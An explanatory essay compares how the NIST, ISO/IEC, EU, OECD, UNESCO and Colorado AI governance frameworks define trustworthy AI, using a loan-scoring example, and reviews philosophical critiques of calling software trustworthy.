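# How AI Risk Management Frameworks Define Trustworthiness, and Whose Values Decide

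## What is an AI risk management framework?

An AI risk management framework is a document that sets out how an organisation should identify, assess, reduce and monitor the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments, standards bodies and expert groups write these frameworks for the companies and public agencies that build or use AI. A framework may be voluntary guidance or part of a law with penalties. The stated aim of most frameworks is to make AI "trustworthy".

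Suppose a personal loan company buys a scoring system from a software company. The system, trained on past loans, estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and the lender refuses most people who score below a cutoff. The software company is the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market (American laws tend to say "developer"). The lender is the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. Both are stakeholders, meaning people or bodies with an interest in the system, and so are the loan officers who read the scores and the regulator who supervises the lender. An affected party is a person or group whose life the system's use can change, whether or not they use it or know of it. Here, the affected parties include the applicants and the child of an applicant who needs the loan to pay for a move.

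### Risk and the risk management cycle

Most of these documents define risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 dollars and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100,000 dollars both have an expected loss of 100 dollars. Many people would still treat the two differently because the larger loss could ruin them, so even this simple calculation involves a choice about how much extra weight to give to disaster. Multiplying also requires a common unit for severity, and there is no obvious unit that covers both a refused loan and a leaked bank statement.

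Organisations usually manage risk in a cycle. A lender that uses AI to score loan applications, for example, first identifies what could go wrong. The system might refuse people who would have repaid, or approve people who then sink into debt. The lender assesses each risk, for instance by running the system on several years of old applications and counting the errors. It reduces the risks it can, perhaps by having a loan officer review every score near the cutoff. After launch it monitors the results, because a system trained on data from one economy may misjudge applicants when conditions change. If it finds new problems, it repeats the cycle.

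The risk that remains after these measures is called residual risk, and risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation is willing to bear in pursuit of its aims. The lender goes ahead when the residual risk is within its tolerance. This is unremarkable for an ordinary business risk such as defaults, where the lender stands to lose mainly its own money. But here the lender still decides how much risk is acceptable, even though applicants bear a good part of it.

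### Guidance, standards and law

The best-known voluntary framework is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, released in January 2023 and is now revising. It has four functions. An organisation sets policies and responsibilities (Govern), identifies the context and the risks that arise in it (Map), assesses those risks (Measure) and decides what to do about them (Manage). It can adapt these functions to a particular setting in a "profile", which reflects its requirements, resources and risk tolerance. Nobody certifies that a company has followed the framework, and NIST does not punish companies that haven't.

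ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, which means it sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself, such as who is responsible for what, which policies it keeps and how often it reviews them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, published it in December 2023. According to Dhiman's *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), it has 38 controls under nine objectives. An accredited body audits companies that want a certificate, which typically lasts three years, with a check each year. The auditor examines a lender's processes, so the lender could in principle hold a certificate and still run a mediocre scoring system. Dhiman also notes that the standard leaves it to context, contract or law to determine what counts as a high or unacceptable risk.

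The European Union's AI Act is a law that has been in force since August 2024. It sorts AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. It bans some practices and sets requirements for a list of "high-risk" uses, including a risk management system, data governance, logging and human oversight. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is one of the listed uses, so the lender's system is high-risk in Europe even if it performs very well in tests. A lender following NIST would instead measure the risk in its own setting and decide for itself how serious it is. Dhiman reports that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk requirements, which now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

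The Act's requirements are broad, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first requests a standard from the European standards bodies. For the AI Act, two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft the standards through a joint committee, whose experts apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, anyone who follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise.

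In May 2026 the Commission still expected the first of these standards to appear during the year. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot replace them, because the Commission found that the international standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires. It therefore asked for a new standard.

### How Colorado gave a voluntary framework legal force

Voluntary guidance can gain legal force when governments adopt it. US agencies and public buyers increasingly treat NIST's framework as an expected baseline, according to Dhiman, so a company may need to follow it to win a contract. A legislature can also write the framework into law, as Colorado did in 2024.

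The Colorado AI Act was to require developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists steps a deployer could take to be presumed to have used such care, including a risk management programme, an impact assessment and a yearly review of each system.

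The final text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), also gave companies a defence against a suit by the attorney general. The company had to find and cure the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to comply otherwise with both the latest version of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or with one that the attorney general had designated. The company bore the burden of proof, and the defence applied only to the attorney general's enforcement of this act. Under a late version of the bill, the same documents also served as a standard for judging whether a deployer's risk management programme was reasonable.

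The defence looks awkward in two ways. NIST's framework sets no threshold for compliance, so the attorney general or a court would have had to decide what "compliance" meant. The legislators also referred to the latest version of the framework, so NIST, a federal agency, could have changed the Colorado defence just by revising its guidance.

No company ever used it, because Colorado repealed the act before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The lawyers Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the change to complaints from the federal government and industry that the first law was too restrictive.

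The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not mention NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 or any other risk management framework. It drops the general duty of reasonable care and, as the law firm Goodwin's briefing *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes, the impact assessments. Instead, the lender would mostly have to give applicants information. It must tell them that it uses automated decision-making technology. If the technology materially influences a refusal, the lender has thirty days to describe, in plain language, the decision and the technology's part in it. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and to have the decision reconsidered by someone with the authority to overrule it, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

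The new law expressly provides that the lender's compliance is no defence under any other law. Colorado's anti-discrimination statutes still apply, and fault is divided between developer and deployer according to their share in the violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company sixty days to fix a violation before suing, if a cure seems possible and the violation was neither knowing nor repeated. A company no longer needs to have adopted a risk management framework to benefit from fixing a violation, so this legal reason for adopting one has disappeared.

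The new duties begin on 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November. A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay them, as *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) noted in May. The attorney general's detailed rules were still an interim draft in October, and the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations under them (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

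### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude that a person has towards someone or something, and trustworthiness is the quality of deserving it. People often trust a system more or less than it deserves. A loan officer may trust a scoring system that errs constantly, and applicants may distrust one that would treat them well. Advertising alone can raise trust, but a company can raise trustworthiness only by changing the system or how it uses it. Reliance requires less than trust. People rely on a thing when they act on the expectation that it will work, as a commuter relies on a bus timetable, and they can do so grudgingly or because they have no alternative. An applicant who needs money this week may rely on the lender's system for that reason. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be trustworthy or only reliable. The frameworks mostly define trustworthiness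 by a list of characteristics or by what stakeholders expect.

### Facts and value judgements

Whether the lender's system deserves trust depends partly on facts, such as how often it makes errors. The lender can measure this only imperfectly, because it sees whether the people it approved repay but has to estimate whether the people it refused would have repaid. Trustworthiness also depends on which errors matter most, a value judgement that better data can inform but not settle.

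Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose the lender scores 10,000 applicants and is choosing between two cutoffs. With the lower cutoff, it refuses 400 people who would have repaid and approves 300 who default. With the higher cutoff, it refuses 700 who would have repaid and approves 150 who default. The lower cutoff produces fewer errors, 700 against 850, but that count treats a wrongful refusal and a default as equally bad. Let w be the badness of a wrongful refusal when a default counts as 1. The total badness is then 400w + 300 for the lower cutoff and 700w + 150 for the higher one, and these are equal when w is 0.5. The lender should therefore prefer the lower cutoff if it thinks a wrongful refusal is more than half as bad as a default, and the higher one if it thinks a refusal is less than half as bad.

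Two people could agree on the test results and still disagree about the cutoff. A lender that considers only its own finances will probably set w low, because a lost customer costs it some interest while a default can cost it most of the loan. Someone who needs the loan to buy a car for getting to work would presumably set w higher.

The lender faces other value judgements too, and if nobody there discusses them, the provider's default settings may end up deciding:

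- Whose losses count? The lender could consider applicants only, or also their families and the people who never apply because they expect a refusal.
- Which consequences are harms at all? Lost money surely is one. Humiliation, or a debt that the borrower should never have been able to take on, is more open to argument.
- What would it mean to treat applicants fairly? Equal approval rates across groups and equal error rates are different goals, and someone has to choose which groups to compare.
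- How much accuracy is it worth giving up for a system whose refusals a loan officer can explain, or for one that needs less personal data?
- How much residual risk is acceptable, and does anyone outside the lender have to agree?

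## How do the main frameworks define trustworthiness?

A definition of trustworthiness settles some of these questions in advance. If it includes privacy, the lender has to consider privacy even if nobody there would have raised it. If it refers only to what stakeholders expect, privacy matters when some stakeholder expects it, and the lender first has to find out whether anyone does.

### NIST's seven characteristics

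NIST defines trustworthy AI by a list of trustworthiness characteristics, meaning qualities that help to make a system trustworthy. The list is in the third chapter of its framework, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), and has seven entries:

- **Valid and reliable.** Objective evidence confirms that the system does what its intended use requires, and it keeps doing so over time. The lender's score has to predict repayment among the lender's own applicants, who may differ from the people in the training data.
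- **Safe.** Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment.
- **Secure and resilient.** It resists attacks and copes with unexpected events, or at least fails gracefully.
- **Accountable and transparent.** People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the results.
- **Explainable and interpretable.** People can find out how the system works and what its outputs mean.
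- **Privacy-enhanced.** The design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over information about themselves.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed.** The organisation deals with discrimination and other concerns about equality and equity.

NIST's diagram sets two of these entries apart. "Valid and reliable" is the base for the others, because NIST considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. If the lender's score predicts nothing, strong encryption will not make it trustworthy. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside the rest, because it relates to all of them. NIST notes that a transparent system can still be insecure or unfair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is. A lender that cannot see how the software company tested for bias has to rely on the company's assurances.

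NIST also separates three ideas that people often confuse. Transparency can show what happened, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what that means for the user. For a refused loan applicant, the "what" might be a score of 540 against a cutoff of 600. The "how" is the way the model combined income, past debts and length of credit history. The "why" might be that the applicant has had a bank account for only four months. The applicant would probably find the "why" most useful, but a lender could publish plenty of technical detail without giving it.

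NIST calls trustworthiness "a social concept that ranges across a spectrum" and says it is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. Taken literally, this means that a system's weakest characteristic decides how trustworthy it is. If two lending systems were marked out of ten for accuracy, privacy and fairness, one with three 6s would be more trustworthy than one with 9, 9 and 3, even though its average is lower. NIST does not provide such marks, though, and it adds that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting. A lender could therefore discount a low mark by deciding that the characteristic hardly matters in its case.

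The word "social" also matters because NIST ties the characteristics to how organisations behave and to the decisions of the people who build, supply data for and oversee a system. Identical software can therefore be more trustworthy at one lender than at another. NIST expects a developer and a deployer to see the same characteristic differently. It leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, and the balance between characteristics depends on the context of use (the purpose, setting, users and affected parties). NIST describes the source of the values by referring to criteria "that are of value to interested parties". It sets the topics that a lender has to consider but leaves most of the answers to the lender.

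### ISO/IEC's definition by expectations

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), technical specification TS 5723, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The vocabulary covers information technology in general, so the definition has to fit a payment network, a dataset or a whole company as well as an AI system. An earlier ISO/IEC report on AI, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), uses the same wording.

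According to a note in the vocabulary, "verifiable" includes being measurable and demonstrable by objective evidence. A lender that treats its applicants well but keeps no records is not trustworthy in this sense, even if it assures them of its good intentions.

Verification also requires someone to turn each expectation into a requirement, because ISO/IEC's 2020 report describes it as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils "specified requirements". Applicants might expect a fair hearing, and the lender might specify that it will answer every complaint within ten days. An auditor can easily check whether the lender meets that deadline, but the requirement leaves out much of what the applicants meant by a fair hearing. Expectations that are hard to measure will tend to lose the most when they are turned into requirements.

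The definition does not specify which stakeholders have to be satisfied. The 2020 report defines a stakeholder very broadly, as any person, group or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or believe itself to be affected. This covers the lender's shareholders, a refused applicant, the applicant's child and probably a rival lender. Their expectations conflict, since the shareholders expect few defaults and the applicant expects a loan. No cutoff will satisfy everyone, so someone has to choose whose expectations to meet, and the definition contains no rule for choosing. The report's two entries for "value" do not help much either. One defines it as a unit of data and the other as the beliefs and standards of an organisation, so neither covers an applicant's values.

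Expectations can also be too low. Read literally, the definition would let the lender become more trustworthy by announcing that one refusal in five will be a mistake, because applicants would then expect less. Most people would call the announcement honest, but few would think the system deserved more trust. ISO and IEC presumably did not intend this, and a lender that consults well-informed stakeholders would mostly avoid the problem. But the definition sets no minimum, and the 2020 report excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope.

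A note to the 2022 definition gives fifteen examples of characteristics, from accountability and accuracy to transparency and usability, but does not include fairness. The list is not exhaustive, so a stakeholder who expects fairness can add it, but only if that stakeholder is included in the discussion. NIST took its definitions of reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety from this vocabulary, so the two texts agree on much of the engineering, though they differ on its purpose.

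ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Trustworthiness* (2026) records that an advisory group proposed the definition in 2019 after identifying common elements in existing standards work, which may explain why it is so general. The definition may soon get more detail, since a fuller standard on the concept, ISO/IEC 31303, had reached a vote on its draft by October 2026.

### Rights, principles and requirements in the EU guidelines

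The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a body of independent experts appointed by the European Commission, presented its guidelines in April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. This means it complies with the law, respects ethical principles and values, and is technically sound in a way that takes account of its social environment. A system needs all three. The group mostly explained the ethical and robust parts and left lawfulness to the law.

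The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI derive four ethical principles from fundamental rights in the EU treaties, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law. These rights include human dignity, individual freedom and equality. The four principles are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can understand what a system is for and how it reaches its decisions.

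Nobody can test a system directly against a principle such as autonomy, so the group set out seven requirements based on its principles. Autonomy leads to *human agency and oversight*. Prevention of harm leads to *technical robustness and safety*, including a fallback plan, and to *privacy and data governance*. Explicability leads to *transparency*, which covers the data, the system and the business model. Fairness leads to *diversity, non-discrimination and fairness*, which includes access for people with disabilities, and to *accountability*, which includes audits and accessible redress. The group linked the remaining requirement, *societal and environmental well-being*, to both fairness and the prevention of harm, and extended it to future generations and other living beings.

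The group distinguished three kinds of human oversight. With a "human in the loop", a loan officer can intervene in each decision. With a "human on the loop", the officer watches the system at work and steps in when something looks wrong. A "human in command" decides whether and when to use the system. These options differ greatly in cost and in how much control they give the lender, and the guidelines allow any of them in the right setting.

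A definition based on rights covers unfair treatment even when the applicant expects it. Suppose an applicant has been refused so often because of her ethnicity that she now expects it. Another such refusal would go against nobody's expectations, so it would not breach a definition based purely on them. It would breach the expert group's definition because it violates her right to equal treatment, whatever she expects and whether or not the lender considered her a stakeholder. Applying the group's definition still requires judgement, since the group accepted that its principles can conflict and offered no fixed formula for resolving those conflicts. It did hold that some rights, such as dignity, can never be traded off.

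In July 2020 the group added the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a checklist for developers and deployers that want to apply the requirements. The lender uses it to assess itself.

### The OECD and UNESCO texts

Two international organisations have also published principles that many governments have accepted. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. They consist of five principles for "trustworthy AI" and five recommendations to governments. The five principles cover:

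- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The OECD defines terms such as "AI actor" and "stakeholder", but not "trustworthy". In practice, a system counts as trustworthy if its makers and operators follow the OECD's principles. Stakeholders include everyone AI systems affect, directly or indirectly. The duties fall on AI actors, the people and organisations with an active role in a system's lifecycle, such as a software company or a lender. One duty is to give people harmed by a system enough information to challenge its output.

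The 2024 revision made several of the values more explicit. It named environmental sustainability and added that AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. It also called for ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The revised principles are not legally binding, but governments that adhere to them make a political commitment.

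UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* has the widest scope of the main frameworks. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021. It sets out four values: human rights and dignity, flourishing environments and ecosystems, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. It also sets out ten principles, including proportionality, human oversight, sustainability and public literacy about AI. The Recommendation treats trustworthiness as the outcome of putting these principles into practice, so trustworthiness depends more on what governments and companies do around a piece of software than on the software itself.

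Proportionality applies earlier than most of the other characteristics, because the lender would have to justify using AI for this purpose, and using this particular method, before testing its scoring system. UNESCO also says that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not hand over life-and-death decisions to them. These limits are unlikely to affect a lender unless its "creditworthiness" score starts to draw on how people behave in other parts of their lives.

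### The AI Act's use of the word, and its timetable

The EU's AI Act, the only law among these texts, never defines "trustworthy", though the word appears in its statement of aims. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026) restates those aims, which include wider use of "human-centric and trustworthy AI" together with strong safeguards for people's health, safety and basic rights. Trustworthiness is thus partly a matter of economic policy, because legislators want Europeans to use more AI and expect them to do so if they can trust it.

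For the meaning of "trustworthy", the Act refers back to the expert group in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles. *Recital 7*, on the European Commission's site, states that the rules for high-risk systems should take the group's guidelines into account. *Recital 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the group's seven requirements but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". The group had given them a stronger status, presenting them as requirements a system should meet to count as trustworthy.

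Several of the expert group's seven requirements became binding articles for high-risk systems in the EU AI Act, including human oversight, transparency, data governance and technical robustness. The Act leaves environmental well-being largely to voluntary codes of conduct. It is probably best read as treating a high-risk system as trustworthy enough for the EU market when it meets the binding requirements, with the rest of the expert group's ethics encouraged but not required.

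The 2026 regulation, in force since 27 July, put into law the postponement that EU negotiators had agreed in May, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now has these main steps:

- **1 August 2024:** the Act entered into force.
- **2 February 2025:** the definitions and the first bans began to apply.
- **2 August 2025:** obligations began for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots.
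- **2 August 2026:** transparency rules began to apply, and so did enforcement of the rules already in effect.
- **2 December 2026:** new bans began on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material.
- **2 December 2027:** the requirements begin for high-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028:** they begin for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

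The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply to uses such as credit scoring from August 2026. The legislators said they delayed the requirements because technical standards and guidance were late and countries were slow to set up national authorities.

For the lending example, an exemption may matter more than the delay. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use before the Act's rules for it start to apply, those rules apply to its provider and deployer only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Union made clear in the 2026 regulation that a single unit is enough to exempt the whole type and model. If the software company lawfully sells its scoring system to one lender in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to other private lenders for years without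 meeting the high-risk requirements. How long the exemption lasts may then depend on whether retraining the system on newer loans counts as a significant change in its design.

### How the definitions compare

| Framework | Form of definition | Source of the values | Addressee | Legal force | What is left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST (2023) | Seven characteristics, one of them the base and one cutting across the rest | What interested parties value | Organisations that build or use AI | Voluntary | Metrics, thresholds, balance between characteristics |
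| ISO/IEC (2022) | One sentence about meeting expectations verifiably | Stakeholders' expectations | Organisations that make, use or assess information technology | Voluntary, unless a contract or law adopts it | Whose expectations count, and how high they should be |
| EU expert group (2019) | Three components, four principles, seven requirements | Fundamental rights | Developers, deployers and others involved with AI | Voluntary | What to do when principles conflict |
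| OECD (2019, revised 2024) | Five principles, no separate definition | Human rights and democratic values | AI actors, with recommendations to governments | Not binding | How to measure compliance with each principle |
| UNESCO (2021) | Four values and ten principles, with trustworthiness as the outcome | Human rights, dignity and the environment | Member states first, also companies | Not binding | How each state turns the principles into law |
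| EU AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | No definition, but binding requirements for high-risk systems | The EU Charter and product safety law | Mainly providers and deployers | Binding, with fines | What "trustworthy" means beyond compliance, and how much residual risk is acceptable |

The lists overlap heavily on safety, security, privacy, transparency and accountability, but less on anything that might limit whether or how much an organisation uses AI.

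The expert group makes environmental well-being a requirement, UNESCO makes it a value, and the OECD includes it in its opening principle. NIST's seven characteristics mention the environment only under safety, as something a system should not endanger, and ISO/IEC's fifteen examples do not include it. This omission may matter little for the lender's small scoring model, which uses little electricity, but it would matter more if the lender replaced that model with a large language model that reads every applicant's bank statements. Under the expert group's list, the lender would have to consider the extra energy. It could address NIST's seven characteristics without doing so, but elsewhere in its framework NIST counts damage to the environment among the harms of AI, and its Measure function calls for an assessment of the environmental impact of training and managing models.

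Human agency is also missing from NIST's seven characteristics. NIST mentions human autonomy under privacy, and human intervention as one way to keep a system safe. ISO/IEC's closest equivalent is "controllability", a property that lets "a human or another external agent" intervene in the system's functioning. The other agent could be a second machine. A lender could satisfy this definition with software that switches off the scoring system when error rates climb, but it would still need a person to meet the expert group's requirement.

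ISO/IEC's examples include usability, authenticity and availability, which none of the other texts treats as a main heading. These matter alongside dignity and ecosystems, because an applicant who cannot load the form on a phone may never reach the stage at which fairness or privacy comes up.

### One lending system under several definitions

Suppose the lender's system approves or refuses every applicant automatically. It predicts repayment well, has similar error rates across the groups the lender compared, keeps its data secure, and gives each refused applicant a reason in plain language, but no employee can change a refusal.

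Under ISO/IEC's definition, whether a lender's AI system is trustworthy depends on whose expectations the lender counts. If it counts only itself, its investors and its regulator as stakeholders, it might record their expectations as a default rate below 4%, a decision within a minute and no data leaks. The system passes if an auditor confirms that it meets all three. If the lender also asks applicants, and they expect to be able to put their case to a person, the system fails because it doesn't let them.

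The system would probably do well under NIST's list too. NIST recommends considering human intervention where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors, so a careful lender might add a review. But another lender could cite the test results to argue that so few errors do not justify the cost, and nothing in the seven characteristics clearly contradicts that argument.

The expert group's guidelines leave much less room to call the system trustworthy, because no human oversees individual refusals and applicants have no real redress. Having a manager who can switch off the whole system doesn't help an applicant who was wrongly refused, though the lender might argue that this manager is a "human in command". The system could also fail on lawfulness, because EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions. It would also fit poorly with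 the OECD's principle that people harmed by a system should be able to challenge its output, since a challenge achieves little if no one can act on it.

Whether the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to a system depends on when the provider first sells it. For example, a provider that first sells a high-risk system in 2028 has to design it so that people can oversee it and override its output. If the provider first sold the system in 2026 and does not change its design, those requirements do not apply, although data protection law still does.

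Suppose the lender responds by having a loan officer review every refusal. It has only two officers, so each review takes three weeks. This removes the expert group's main objections, and the system may well satisfy all seven of the group's requirements. But many applicants need money this week and expect an answer within days. That expectation is reasonable and easy to measure, and the system no longer meets it. If applicants count as stakeholders, the system now fails ISO/IEC's definition of trustworthiness.

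## Can a list of characteristics make a system trustworthy?

Most of these definitions rest on the assumptions that software can be trustworthy and that it becomes so by meeting certain conditions. Critics have questioned both.

### Is "trustworthy AI" a category mistake?

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU's High-Level Expert Group, attacked the phrase "trustworthy AI" within days of the release of the group's guidelines. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* (2019) reproduces extracts from his commentary, in which he calls the idea "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

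Metzinger also had the practical worry that good, robust AI can help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively. Suppose the lender wants to find people who are desperate enough to accept a ruinous interest rate but will probably keep up the payments. Applicants would then be worse off each time its scoring system became more accurate.

Much of the philosophy behind the distinction between trust and reliance goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). For Baier, trust is reliance on someone's good will. Her first approximation is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", and someone who trusts in this sense can be betrayed. She contrasts this with Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because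 they were not relying on his good will. Trust and plain reliance often mix. Customers may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust him to want them unharmed.

A scoring system has no good will, so on Baier's account an applicant can rely on it but not trust it. If it miscalculates her score, she has reason to be disappointed, and if the lender knew about the fault and kept using the system, she has reason to feel betrayed by the lender.

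However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Onora O'Neill and other philosophers object that people can trust others without presuming good will, as they arguably do with strangers. An applicant may trust a lender without assuming that anyone there cares about her.

Katherine Hawley replaced good will with commitment in her account of trust, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* contrasts with Baier's. For Hawley, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. If a colleague always brings too much lunch to work, others may come to rely on the leftovers, but she betrays nobody by eating everything one day, because she never undertook to feed them. Distrust requires a commitment too. Most people don't rely on their friends to buy them champagne five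 days a week, as a University of St Andrews page on Hawley's work points out, but it would be strange to say they distrust them.

Hawley's account suits lending rather well, because a lender can commit itself to judging applications fairly, whatever its staff feel about the applicants. But software cannot make commitments, so Hawley's account supports Metzinger as much as Baier's does.

Some philosophers hold that trusting someone just means judging the risk of relying on them to be low. On this view, a well-tested scoring system could be trustworthy in the same sense as a person. Critics usually object that this loses the difference between trust and mere reliance, which most philosophers want to keep. Still, "nonsense" seems too strong for a phrase that makes sense on one of the competing theories.

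Defenders of the phrase "trustworthy AI" can also treat it as shorthand. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes trust in AI as relying on the system to act as expected and trusting its developers not to exploit that confidence. The phrase would then mean software that works as expected, from developers who deserve trust. Michele Loi had asked for this to be clarified in *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, a comment for the organisation AlgorithmWatch and a group of Swiss researchers on the expert group's draft. Loi asked whether the AI, the people behind it, or both were supposed to be trustworthy, and what "trustworthy" added to "reliable" or "ethical".

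The shorthand works only if someone examines the people as well as the software. NIST ties its characteristics to how organisations behave, but an assessor could check the predatory lender's system against all seven and find it valid, secure, private and well explained. The assessor might object on safety grounds, since ruinous debt endangers people's property. But none of the seven covers the lender's intentions or whether it has kept its promises.

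Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, reports that Hawley doubted whether the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups, such as companies. If she was right, calling the company trustworthy instead of the system would not help much, and the word would have to refer to particular people. Bennett thinks the distinction does apply, because groups can also have commitments and act on them.

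It is also unclear how much a company's motives matter. Russell Hardin argues that people are trustworthy when they take others' interests into account because they want the relationship to continue, as a lender hoping for repeat business might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of an employer who treats women well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He is reliable, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. A lender might similarly disregard borrowers' interest in no longer needing to borrow, while treating them well in every other respect.

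Engineers use "trustworthy" more modestly, to describe software that keeps the properties its job requires. They can test for those properties, but not for good will. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) defines trustworthiness as the capabilities a system must maintain to function correctly in its context. Ferrario uses this definition to decide when two systems count as the same system. They must perform the same technical function, such as predicting credit risk, be subject to the same trustworthiness criteria, and maintain compatible levels of trustworthiness.

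This also answers another of Loi's questions, whether people should reconsider their trust when developers retrain a model. Suppose one criterion is that error rates in any two groups of applicants differ by at most two percentage points. If the gap moves from 1.5 points to 1.6 after retraining, the lender still has the same system in this respect, but if it jumps to six, the lender has a different system and the old approval should not carry over. Baier would presumably call all of this reliability rather than trustworthiness. The choice of word hardly matters within an engineering team, but applicants may well take "trustworthy" as a promise about how the lender will treat them.

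### From acceptable risk to warranted trust

The idea that trust is a matter of low enough risk also appears in debates about European law. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the European Commission conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. Their argument, which concerns the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, goes roughly like this:

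1. The Commission wanted Europeans to use more AI and believed that a lack of trust was holding them back.
2. It therefore proposed a law to make AI trustworthy. Providers of high-risk systems would have to put them through a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before sale.
3. Those requirements centred on acceptable risk. The proposal banned practices with unacceptable risks and required the residual risks of high-risk systems to be acceptable.
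4. In effect, a system became trustworthy once someone had judged its risks acceptable.
5. That judgement depends on values as well as facts. The proposal left most of it to providers, who want to sell their systems, and defined no role for the people about whom the systems make decisions.
6. A system can pass this test without giving those people good reason to trust it, so trustworthiness and acceptable risk are different things.

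The last step needs the most support, and Laux and colleagues offer several kinds, one of which concerns time. A conformity assessment judges whether a system's risks are acceptable before it goes on sale, whereas an organisation has to keep earning trust through controls, communication and accountability. Suppose an assessor finds the risks of the lender's system acceptable in January. In March the lender discovers that the system misreads the income of self-employed people, but tells nobody. An applicant who then trusts the lender because of the January assessment is making a mistake, even though the assessment was sound.

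Trust can also rise without an increase in trustworthiness. In a Japanese experiment on nursing-care plans, Aoki found that more people trusted an AI-assisted plan over one made without AI when they were told that a human was still involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues point out that such an assurance could raise trust even if the human has almost no influence. For example, a lender could gain trust by telling applicants that a loan officer confirms every refusal, even if the officer spends only four seconds on each one.

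The UK required annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, partly to make research more trustworthy through openness. According to O'Neill, whom Laux and colleagues cite, the reports seem only to have increased public mistrust of scientists and drug companies. They may still have been worth publishing, but a government cannot count on transparency to produce trust.

Researchers have found a strong correlation between trust in institutions and willingness to accept the risks those institutions manage, but they are less sure which causes the other. If people accept a risk because they already trust the institution in charge, the AI Act would depend on people already having some of the trust it was meant to create.

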